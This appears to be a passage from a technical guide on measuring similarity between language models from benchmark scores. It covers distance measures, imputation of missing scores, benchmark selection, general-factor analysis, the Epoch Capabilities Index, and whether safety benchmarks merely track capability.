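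Cosine similarity is nearly always high for raw scores, because no score is negative. Ash and Birch, whose vectors are (80, 60, 70) and (60, 80, 70), have opposite strengths in maths and coding. Their cosine similarity is still 0.97, although their correlation is −1.

A high correlation is weak evidence of likeness too, since most models do badly on the same benchmarks. *SimBA* (Subramani, Gomez and Diab, 2025) tested whether a straight line, an exponential curve or a power law could predict one model's scores from another's. On HELM, a broad suite of language tasks, at least one of the three explained half or more of the variation for 386 of 406 pairs of models (95%), so a fit that good cannot single out models that are especially alike.

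Euclidean distance also grows with the number of benchmarks. Two models that differ by 10 points on every benchmark are 17.3 apart on three benchmarks and 34.6 apart on twelve. Dividing the sum of squared differences by the number of benchmarks before taking the root gives 10 in both cases. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use this version, the root-mean-square distance, to find similar models.

Sampling error separates the score vectors of even equally good models. If each score has a standard error of s and the errors are independent, the typical Euclidean distance over n benchmarks is s√(2n). For nine benchmarks of 500 items each, at 80% accuracy, this distance is about 7.6 points. It is smaller when both models answer the same items and their errors partly coincide.

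Because one general factor accounts for much of the variation in scores, the Euclidean distance between two models mostly reflects the difference in their overall strength. Two models at a distance of zero have the same scores, but they may have got different items right.

### Missing scores

No organisation runs every model on every benchmark, and developers choose different benchmarks for their reports. Sassella and colleagues listed 49 benchmarks from the papers that introduced four well-known models, and most appeared in only one paper.

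Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public results for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found scores for 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs. They then merged near-duplicates and dropped models and benchmarks with few scores. That left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores for 23.3% of the pairs.

One solution is to keep only models that have a score on every chosen benchmark (complete cases). In this table, that leaves 42 models for a set of four benchmarks but only six for a set of thirteen. The comparisons then require no guesses about missing scores, but they cover very few models or very few skills.

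Another option is to compare each pair of models on whatever benchmarks they share, but the distances then cover different sets of benchmarks. If Birch had only a facts score, its distance from Ash would be 0, because both score 70 on facts. Cedar, with all three scores, would be a root-mean-square distance of 2 from Ash. Birch would look like the nearer model, although its distance from Ash over all three benchmarks is 16.3.

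The third solution is *imputation*, which fills each gap with an estimate. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* kept models with at least eight scores, converted the scores to logits and filled each gap with an average from the five nearest neighbours, giving closer ones more weight.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, BenchPress, also works on logits. It starts from the overall average, adds one amount for the model's strength and another for the benchmark's easiness, then corrects for the particular pairing of model and benchmark. They tested it by hiding half of each model's scores and predicting them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points. Predictions this accurate can separate a strong model from a weak one, but the error is more than twice the gap between Ash and Cedar on any benchmark.

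Imputation also makes models look more alike than they are, because it fills in missing scores with values typical of similar models. If Birch's coding score were missing, the estimate would probably be too low, and the apparent strength that sets Birch apart from Ash would shrink or disappear.

Many statistical methods assume that scores are missing at random. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) considers this unlikely, since a model's age, developer and popularity all affect which benchmarks it is tested on. He also found that when many scores are missing, predictions can seem more reliable than they are. In a version of the BenchPress data with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, he used five benchmarks to predict the others. According to the estimated correlations, the predictions should have explained 76% of the variance, but they did slightly worse than always predicting the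 average. On MMLU's 57 subjects, where no scores were missing, the expected and actual figures were both 92%.

This result is compatible with BenchPress's median error of 4.6 points. A few very bad predictions don't affect a median, but they dominate Smola's measure because it squares the errors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted from half of a model's known scores, which is usually more than five scores. An imputed table can therefore be right about most scores and badly wrong about a few, and those few can strongly affect a Euclidean distance, which also squares differences.

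### Choosing and weighting benchmarks

A vector includes only the skills that someone chose to test. Leaving out coding would make Ash and Birch look closer, and adding a second coding benchmark would push them further apart. As in an index, each benchmark can have a weight:

weighted distance = √Σwᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Equal weighting is also a choice, because it counts a skill once for every benchmark that tests it. Suppose the third benchmark in the A, B and C example came in four near-identical versions with the same scores. The Euclidean distance from A to B would rise from 37.4 to 41.2, and the distance from A to C would rise from 24.5 to 42.4, so B would become A's nearest neighbour. Giving each version a quarter of the original benchmark's weight restores the original distances.

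Such overlap is common. Smola examined the scores of 5,452 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and found that two statistical dimensions accounted for 90% of the variance. Professional psychology was the best single stand-in for 27 other subjects. If a vector has a separate entry for each MMLU subject but only one for coding, coding will have almost no effect on the distances between models.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos reduce overlap by keeping one version of each benchmark family. They also keep one version of each model that appears with several reasoning settings, because one setting's scores would otherwise reveal another's. The Mahalanobis distance handles overlap more automatically, using the inverse of the correlation matrix to give correlated benchmarks less weight. But Smola notes that this inverse magnifies errors in the correlations, so it is a poor choice for sparse tables.

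Subramani and colleagues' method, SimBA, looks for a small set of representative benchmarks using only the table of scores, without the items or the models' answers. It works as follows:

1. Correct each score for guessing, and set scores below chance to 0.
2. Calculate how similar every pair of datasets is, based on how the models score on them.
3. Choose the dataset that is most similar, on average, to all the others.
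4. Keep adding the dataset that most improves the average similarity between each dataset and its closest match in the chosen set.

To check a chosen set, they calculate how often each model beats the others on it, and correlate these win rates with those on the full suite. They call the correlation *coverage* and aim for at least 0.95. They tried nine similarity measures in step 2:

| Suite | Datasets in suite | Needed with the best measure | Needed with Pearson correlation | Needed when picking at random (average) |
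|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 16 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| MMLU | 58 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |
| BigBenchLite | 74 | 21 | 42 | 25.2 |

One dataset chosen by the method is enough to reproduce the ranking on HELM or MMLU, but two or three chosen at random do nearly as well. So few are needed mostly because the datasets overlap, and only slightly because of the method. BigBenchLite is more varied, and 62% of its dataset pairs show no clear relationship. On that benchmark, only two of the nine similarity measures needed fewer datasets than random selection did, and the standard Pearson correlation needed far more.

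Subramani and colleagues also predicted the remaining scores of models held out of the analysis, with a mean squared error near zero. But on a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.05 has a square of only 0.0025, so the mean squared error can be near zero even when the errors are large enough to affect a distance. The researchers also warn that a developer could test a model only on datasets that suit it and use SimBA to claim that these represent the whole suite.

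A representative set of benchmarks can thus rank models on the skills already in the table with less testing, but it cannot predict performance on skills absent from the table. When Smola chose benchmarks without considering a particular group of tasks, his selection predicted scores on that group no better than a random selection did.

### What an average hides

Averaging hides differences both between benchmarks and within them. In the category scores that Raschka calculates from the Artificial Analysis index, Mistral Large 4 has 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science, a gap that can't be seen in its overall index of 26.0. Similarly, a biology test might consist mostly of microbiology, so a model could score well on it while doing poorly on questions about plants.

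Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose HARMONY, a measure of how evenly a model's performance is spread over the parts of a benchmark. They first divide the items into two to twenty groups. Items go into the same group if the model assigns similar probabilities to possible answers on them, so the groups can differ from model to model.

Let wᵢ be group i's share of the items, aᵢ the model's accuracy on it, μ the model's overall accuracy and k the number of groups. Each group gets a closeness score, which is 1 if its accuracy equals the overall accuracy and falls towards 0 as the two move apart:

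Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

The bandwidth b sets how quickly closeness falls. It is 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation of the group accuracies (the median of their distances from the middle value), with a minimum of 0.02. Multiplying closeness by group size and rescaling gives shares that sum to 1, and HARMONY is the entropy of these shares, divided by its maximum:

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / ΣwⱼKⱼ

HARMONY = −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k

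Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal. With four equal groups and an accuracy of 70% on each, HARMONY is 1. With accuracies of 90%, 70%, 70% and 50%, the average is still 70%, but HARMONY drops to 0.79.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found large differences between benchmarks. They then removed items that were very similar to others and remeasured accuracy. It hardly changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, often by a statistically significant amount. However, they removed up to half the items from benchmarks with low HARMONY and as little as 5% from those with high HARMONY, and removing more items would make scores less stable in any case.

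Larger models performed less evenly than smaller ones in the Qwen and Llama families, but more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families. During the training of two OLMo 2 models, evenness as measured by HARMONY first dipped and then rose steadily, although overall accuracy changed only slightly. Two versions of a model can therefore have nearly the same score but a different spread of strengths.

Because HARMONY's bandwidth grows with the spread of accuracies, group scores of 80%, 70%, 70% and 60% also give 0.79, although the gaps are half as large as before. Group sizes affect the value too. A model with identical accuracy on all four groups gets only 0.68 if one group contains 70% of the items and the others 10% each. A low value can therefore come from unequal group sizes or from uneven accuracy, and readers need the size and accuracy of each group to tell which. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend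 reporting HARMONY in addition to such a breakdown.

### What to state with a score distance

Readers can only check or reuse a score distance if they know how the analyst calculated it. A report should state:

- the benchmarks, their versions and weights, and which near-duplicates the analyst merged;
- who ran the tests, and with which harness and settings;
- the normalisation, including any guessing rates, limits or caps;
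- the pool of models, if the normalisation depends on it;
- the treatment of missing scores, with the share of imputed values or the number of benchmarks that each pair has in common;
- the distance formula, and whether it adjusts for the number of benchmarks;
- the typical distance between repeated runs of the same model;
- whether the nearest neighbours change under other reasonable choices.

For the three-model example, one might write, "We compared the models' raw scores on three equally weighted benchmarks, with no scores missing. A's nearest neighbour is C by Euclidean distance and B by cosine similarity."

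## How much one general factor explains

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others, so twelve benchmark scores hold much less information than twelve unrelated numbers. The *general factor* is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the variation in scores across models. If it accounts for nearly all the variation, one index can replace the twelve scores with little loss of information.

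### Extracting one dimension from a table of scores

The usual methods all start from a score matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. *Principal component analysis* looks for the weighted sum of scores that spreads the models out most:

1. Convert each column to z-scores, so that every benchmark has a variance of 1 and p benchmarks have a total variance of p.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks.
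3. Find the weights, with squares that sum to 1, that give the weighted sum of z-scores the largest possible variance. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the largest *eigenvalue* of the correlation table.
4. Divide that eigenvalue by p to get the component's share of the total variance.

If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, the best weights are equal, and the result is easy to calculate:

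largest eigenvalue = 1 + (p − 1)r

share of variance = r + (1 − r)/p

If twelve benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.79, the first principal component explains 81% of the variance. A large first component is therefore little more than a restatement of a high average correlation. Even twelve unrelated benchmarks would give 8%, because the first of p components always explains at least 1/p of the variance.

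Principal components describe all the variance, including noise. *Factor analysis* instead tries to separate what benchmarks share from what is peculiar to each. In its simplest form, a model's z-score on benchmark b is

z_b = l_b × g + e_b

Here g is the model's position on the general factor, l_b is the benchmark's *loading* (how strongly its scores depend on g), and e_b is the *residual*, which covers specific skills and noise. If the residuals are unrelated to each other and to g, two benchmarks can correlate only through g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

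Suppose three benchmarks have correlations of 0.72 (first and second), 0.63 (first and third) and 0.56 (second and third). The first benchmark's squared loading on the general factor is 0.72 × 0.63/0.56 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. The other two loadings are 0.8 and 0.7. The factor explains 81%, 64% and 49% of the variance in the three benchmarks. With more than three benchmarks, usually no set of loadings on one factor reproduces every correlation exactly, so software finds the best fit and can add further factors.

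In item response theory, whose S-shaped curve appeared earlier, software estimates an ability for every model, along with a difficulty and a slope for every item, by choosing the values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Kearns gives the version for multiple choice, which adds the chance c of guessing correctly:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Because of guessing, a model whose ability θ equals the difficulty b of a four-option item answers it correctly 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. The estimated difficulties make results comparable even when the models answer different items. But the standard item response model assumes a single ability, so plausible ability estimates are not evidence that there is only one.

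### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Few models have taken both the easy benchmarks of 2020 and the hard ones of 2026. To put them on one scale anyway, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the item response curve to whole benchmark scores:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is steep when the items are about equally hard. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

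Three imaginary models show how the joining works. Suppose that both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Elm | 73% | not tested |
| Fir | 88% | 27% |
| Hazel | not tested | 50% |

On the easy benchmark, Elm's 73% corresponds to a capability of 1 and Fir's 88% to a capability of 2. Fir's 27% on the hard benchmark puts its capability one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. Hazel scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 3. Hazel is therefore two units more capable than Elm, although the two have no benchmark in common.

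The comparison depends entirely on Fir. If contamination had raised Fir's score on the easy benchmark to 95%, its estimated capability would rise to 2.9 and the hard benchmark's estimated difficulty to 3.9. Hazel's estimated capability would also rise to 3.9, although nothing about Hazel had changed. In real data many models link the benchmarks, so an error in any one model's score matters less.

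Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave the predictions unchanged, as would adding the same number to every capability and difficulty. They therefore set the scale by fixing the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande.

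The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the current version. Before fitting, Epoch corrects scores for guessing and adjusts for known faulty items, so that the highest achievable score becomes 100%. If a model has results at several settings, the index uses the best result on each benchmark, which suits a measure of capability. Models with fewer than four scores don't get an index value.

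Epoch has also replaced the original fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the new version allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes less noise in scores close to 0 or 100%. The ranges matter when models have similar scores. In Epoch AI's data on the leading models, o1 has an index of 142.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6 and o3 147.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90% interval overlaps both of the others, but o3's lies entirely above o1's.

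The method has some weaknesses that more data alone would not fix. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. They also suspect that the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them and the bottom of the curve is nearly flat. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model that excels in one narrow field may get a low index, because the method treats its strength there as a deviation from its general level.

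### The case for a single index

The most thorough recent test, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), uses a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. A single operator had run all the models with one harness. The data covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Zhu based the main results on the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

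Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance. The benchmarks included tests of graduate-level science, long documents, instruction following and command-line work, so the agreement extends well beyond one kind of question.

Zhu then tested whether an index could predict scores that were not used to calculate it. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid or practical work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line tasks), and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking (customer service with software tools). Zhu left out one of these at a time, averaged each model's other eleven scores, and used that average to predict the missing score for models that were not used to fit the prediction formula. The average explained 77% of the variance in the missing scores.

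That is a strong result for such a simple summary, though the eleven remaining scores included the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu did not examine how well academic tests alone would predict practical work.

Across a wider range of sources and test setups, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, correlated almost as strongly (median 0.68) as those from the same category (median 0.79). However, Epoch's notes on its method give these last two figures the other way round.

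Averaging also reduces noise. If all pairs of benchmarks correlate at r because of one shared factor, the squared correlation between that factor and an average of p benchmarks is

pr/(1 + (p − 1)r)

With r = 0.79, one benchmark shares 79% of its variance with the factor, while an average of twelve shares 98%. Averaging largely removes the peculiarities of single benchmarks, such as a few wrong answer keys. But if all twelve use the same testing method, the ability to handle that method stays in the average and becomes part of the "general" factor.

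An index can also predict results outside its own benchmarks. The evaluation group METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes people. Ho and colleagues used their capability estimates to predict the logarithm of the time horizon for held-out models, and the estimates explained 85% of the variance. Single benchmarks explained a median of 62%, across the 18 with enough data. FrontierMath explained 97%, but with only about ten models, so chance may have raised the figure. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so this result covers mainly one kind of work.

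Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor to explain this. Zhu cites a 2024 analysis in which Ilić and Gignac found the same pattern in 591 language models on 12 tests, with an average correlation of 0.73.

Other work kept more than one dimension. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) described each model by its position on a few principal components and used those positions to predict its performance on other tasks, including agent tasks. Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

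The number of factors depends heavily on the rule for counting them. A common rule, *parallel analysis*, generates random data with the same number of rows and columns and keeps only factors whose eigenvalues exceed nearly all of those from the random data. Zhu's largest eigenvalue was 9.53, above the random threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the rule kept one factor. Kearns applied the same type of rule to 4,395 models and 19 tasks and kept five. Random eigenvalues are closer to 1 in a large sample, so a factor too weak to pass in a sample of 96 can pass in a sample of thousands. Finding one factor in Zhu's data therefore means that there is no firm evidence of a second in that sample.

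### Release date and model size

Scores on different language model benchmarks could correlate because newer models tend to be better at everything. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged five to eighteen, running speed and vocabulary would correlate strongly because both increase with age. Most of that correlation would vanish among pupils of the same age.

Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend on the range of models tested. METR's time horizon results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), two models that almost any benchmark would put in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks are more likely to rank models differently when they were released so close together.

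Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor (R² = 0.505, where 1 would be a perfect fit). To remove the effect of release date, Zhu fitted a straight line relating each benchmark's scores to date, subtracted the line's predictions, and repeated the factor analysis on the remainder.

In this three-factor analysis, the first factor's share of the variance explained by all three fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop and with one twice as large. When only one configuration per model was kept, the share started higher, at 90.2%, and fell by 24.1 points.

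Before the analysis, Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points. The drop was 0.1 points short of that, so Zhu reported the prediction as failed. The miss means little, especially as Zhu had based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns's results and kept it after discovering the mistake. The width of the interval is more informative, because it shows that 96 configurations are too few to say how much of the general factor would remain among models of the same age.

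The adjustment also removes real progress. Later models have better training data and methods, and an index should measure the resulting improvement in their abilities. The link with release date is therefore a sign that the index works for tracking progress over several years, but it does not help a buyer choose between two models released in the same month.

Kearns made a similar correction for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training). The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard and covered 19 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34,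 or from 62% to 49% of the total variance.

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is a proxy for model size that analysts mistake for a capability. The figures support a weaker conclusion. Most of the correlation remained after the correction for size, so size cannot be its only source. Larger models may also score higher because they are more capable, in which case size is a cause of the capability rather than a competing explanation for the scores.

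Kearns's prediction tests also count against the stronger reading. Size alone predicted the best models' scores on a held-out task with an average squared error of 3.56, while the principal components of the other scores predicted them with an error of 1.47. In Zhu's data, release date and size together explained 46% of the variance in the held-out economic benchmarks, while the average score explained 77%. A model's other benchmark scores thus contain a good deal of information that its age and size don't.

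Kearns proposes an alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, in which size influences several separate capabilities and these in turn determine the scores. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so no single factor dominated. The model also used logits instead of raw scores, and this change, rather than the correction for size, removed the dominant factor. When Kearns used logits without including size, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%.

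Using logits had the opposite effect in Zhu's data, raising the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. The percentage attributed to the general factor therefore depends on the models, benchmarks and normalisation used.

### When two tests of the same benchmarks disagree

A leaderboard needs separate columns for practical work only if they provide information that the general index doesn't. Zhu examined this in two ways and got different answers.

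The structural test was whether the four economic benchmarks form a factor of their own after adjustment for release date. They did not under the rule set in advance, because parallel analysis again kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. That factor does not clearly represent a distinct ability for practical work, because Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82) and the factual-knowledge test AA-Omniscience (0.69), which are outside the group, also loaded heavily on it. The three factors were also strongly correlated, at up to 0.72.

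For the predictive test, Zhu predicted a held-out economic benchmark in two ways, first from the average of the other eleven scores and then from three factors extracted from those scores. Zhu excluded the held-out benchmark from the factor analysis and re-estimated the factors each time without the models whose scores were being predicted.

Three factors explained 80.8% of the variance, compared with 77.1% for the average, and so removed about a sixth of the error that the average left. The improvement in squared error was 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The improvement was clear for three of the four benchmarks but uncertain for τ²-Bench.

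These results are compatible. To pass the structural test, a second factor must account for more variance than chance would produce in a sample of 96, but a much weaker pattern can still improve predictions slightly and consistently. The gain was no larger for economic benchmarks than for the others, where it averaged 0.048. So the twelve benchmarks contain some information that a single average loses, but that information isn't specifically about economic work.

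The result also depends on the prediction method. Zhu's main results come from ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs and discourages large weights. The result reversed with two methods based on decision trees, which split the models into groups by their scores. Three factors did worse than the average on all four benchmarks, by 0.23 in squared error for one method and 0.18 for the other.

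Ridge regression is more trustworthy here because it predicted better from either set of inputs, and decision trees often do badly with several inputs and so few models. However, Zhu's advance plan did not specify a method. Several factors have a small advantage with the best-performing formulas, but a poor choice of formula is enough to eliminate it.

The first of the three factors, used alone, explained only 11% of the variance in the held-out economic benchmarks, far less than the plain average did. This may be because, as Zhu notes, these data only weakly determine the direction of that factor. Even when a factor accounts for a large share of variance, the software's estimate of it may be a poor score for individual models. On this evidence, a simple average is the safer choice for an index.

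### The Claude component

Epoch AI found an interpretable second dimension. In a principal component analysis of the data behind its index, limited to benchmarks created since 2023, the first component explained about half of the variance. That is well below Zhu's 79.4%, but Epoch's data combine more varied benchmarks, run by different organisations with different setups, and each of these differences tends to lower correlations.

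The second component, which Epoch named "Claudiness", was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

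Ho and colleagues found a related pattern in the errors of their one-dimensional fit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

A later comparison used separate indices for maths and software engineering, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes. Each index keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index, but re-estimates a model's capability from its scores in that field only. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general index of 160.

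Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applied these indices to successive Claude models. Most generations, including the recent ones, were stronger at software engineering than their general index would suggest. The weakness in maths may be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general index in maths. The three analyses draw on overlapping data, so they don't independently confirm one another, but a pattern that lasts over several generations is unlikely to be noise.

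Epoch considers two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on them at the same time.

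Both explanations predict high correlations among the models that companies release, so the size of the first component can't be used to choose between them. They differ over what would happen if a developer worked on only one skill. The other skills would improve too under the deep explanation, but not under the contingent one.

The Claude component is mild evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. Epoch finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability covered everything. But developers might buy specialised data even if training on it improved other skills.

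Epoch suggests a more direct test, which is to find an unusual task that no developer has trained for and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contain.

If one general ability underlies benchmark scores, a model with a high index should also do well on a new kind of task. If developers have instead improved many skills separately, the index is a good guide only to the kinds of task they have worked on.

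### What the general factor does to score distance

The factor equation also shows what the distance between two models consists of. Let Δg be the gap between them on the general factor and Δe_b the gap between their residuals on benchmark b. Their z-scores on that benchmark differ by l_bΔg + Δe_b. Squaring this and adding up over all benchmarks gives

squared distance = (Δg)² × Σl_b² + Σ(Δe_b)² + 2Δg × Σl_bΔe_b

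The first term is the gap in general strength, the second is the gap in residuals, and the third is a cross term. If g is the first principal component, scaled to a variance of 1, the squared loadings add up to the largest eigenvalue, and the cross term is exactly zero because principal component analysis makes the residuals perpendicular to the loadings. In factor analysis, the cross term is zero only on average.

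The expected squared difference between two independent draws from a distribution with a variance of 1 is 2. Over twelve standardised benchmarks, the expected squared distance between two randomly chosen models is therefore 24. With Zhu's largest eigenvalue of 9.53, the general factor contributes 2 × 9.53 = 19.1 of this and the residuals contribute the other 4.9. About four-fifths of the expected squared distance therefore comes from the difference in the models' overall strength.

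The proportion is very different for pairs with similar overall strength. This table assumes a typical residual gap:

| Gap in g, in standard deviations | Squared distance from g | Squared distance from residuals | Share from g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.9 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 33% |
| 1.41 (random pair) | 19.1 | 4.9 | 79% |
| 3 | 85.8 | 4.9 | 95% |

If two models have the same score on the general factor, any distance between them comes from differences in their residuals, which combine specific strengths and weaknesses with noise. A very small distance requires similar general factor scores and similar residuals, so it is more informative than a small gap between two index values.

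Models released at the same time fall between these cases. If release date explains half of the variance in g, as in Zhu's data, the expected squared gap in g between two models of the same age is about 1 instead of 2. The general factor then contributes about 9.4 to the squared distance. If the residuals don't depend on date, they still contribute 4.9, so the general factor's share falls to about two-thirds. This is a rough estimate, but it shows why the general factor explains more of the distance between models released over several years than between the models a buyer is choosing from today.

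To compare profiles regardless of strength, an analyst can calculate a *residual distance*. The analyst estimates each model's g, subtracts the score that g predicts on each benchmark, and measures the distance between the remainders. If all benchmarks have the same loading, this amounts to subtracting each model's average. Ash's scores of 80, 60 and 70 become +10, −10 and 0, and Birch's become −10, +10 and 0. Cedar's scores of 78, 58 and 68 give the same remainders as Ash's. The residual distance is therefore 0 between Ash and Cedar, and 28.3 between Ash and Birch.

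Real residuals are much noisier, because subtracting the general factor removes most of the signal and leaves the sampling error. On GPQA Diamond, a score of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, sampling error makes up (2.8/10)², or 8%, of their variance. If the general factor explains 79% of that variance, the residual is the other 21%, and sampling error makes up nearly 40% of it. If the same models took a new set of equally hard questions, their two sets of residuals would correlate at only about 0.6.

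Differences between harnesses also affect the residuals, where a scaffold that suits one developer's models looks the same as a particular strength in agent work. Errors in the estimates of g and the loadings add further noise. Averaging over many benchmarks makes an index less noisy than a residual distance, which depends on individual scores.

Some of the residual variance is systematic, though. In Zhu's data, the second component, with an eigenvalue of 0.91, accounts for 37% of the variance left after the first. Three factors also predict better than one, which would be impossible if only noise remained. And one component has five Claude models at one end and five OpenAI models at the other, a split that sampling error would not produce.

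Grouping similar benchmarks before comparing residuals keeps more of this signal. Averaging four coding benchmarks with independent errors of equal size halves the error, so a model's advantage in coding is easier to detect than its advantage on any single test. Epoch's separate indices for maths and software engineering use this approach. However, averaging hides how models differ on individual benchmarks within a group.

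## Whether benchmarks measure the traits they are named after

Grouping benchmarks by skill reduces noise only if the labels are right. An analyst who averages four "reasoning" benchmarks, or treats a good score on a "bias" benchmark as a sign of fairness, assumes that each test measures the trait in its name. Benchmark makers choose those names, often with little evidence that they are accurate.

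### How benchmark makers justify their labels

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences. The 16% figure for statistical tests mentioned earlier comes from this review. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined the trait it meant to test, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

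About 78% of the papers defined the trait they aimed to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and even an argument that the tasks resembled real coding could count. Just over a third (35.2%) compared the benchmark with others for similar traits, which is the first step in testing convergent validity.

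GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. Its makers present it as a test of informal reasoning and say that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. It also requires arithmetic, which the score doesn't measure separately. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but want more clarity when people use it as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

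The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). A benchmark's label can also be correct even if its paper doesn't justify it, so researchers have to look at how models score to check the label.

### Safety scores that follow capability

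In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for safety benchmarks. They worried that a company could train a larger model, get a higher score on a "safety" test and present this as progress in safety, a practice they called *safetywashing*.

They first gave each model a general capability score, the first principal component of its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, using 26 chat models for most results. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour here:

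| Benchmark | Intended trait | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

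The component explained 70.8% of the variance in the capability benchmarks, so a typical capability benchmark correlates with it at about √0.708 = 0.84. By this measure, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are almost indistinguishable from capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues use the term *jangle fallacy* for the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names.

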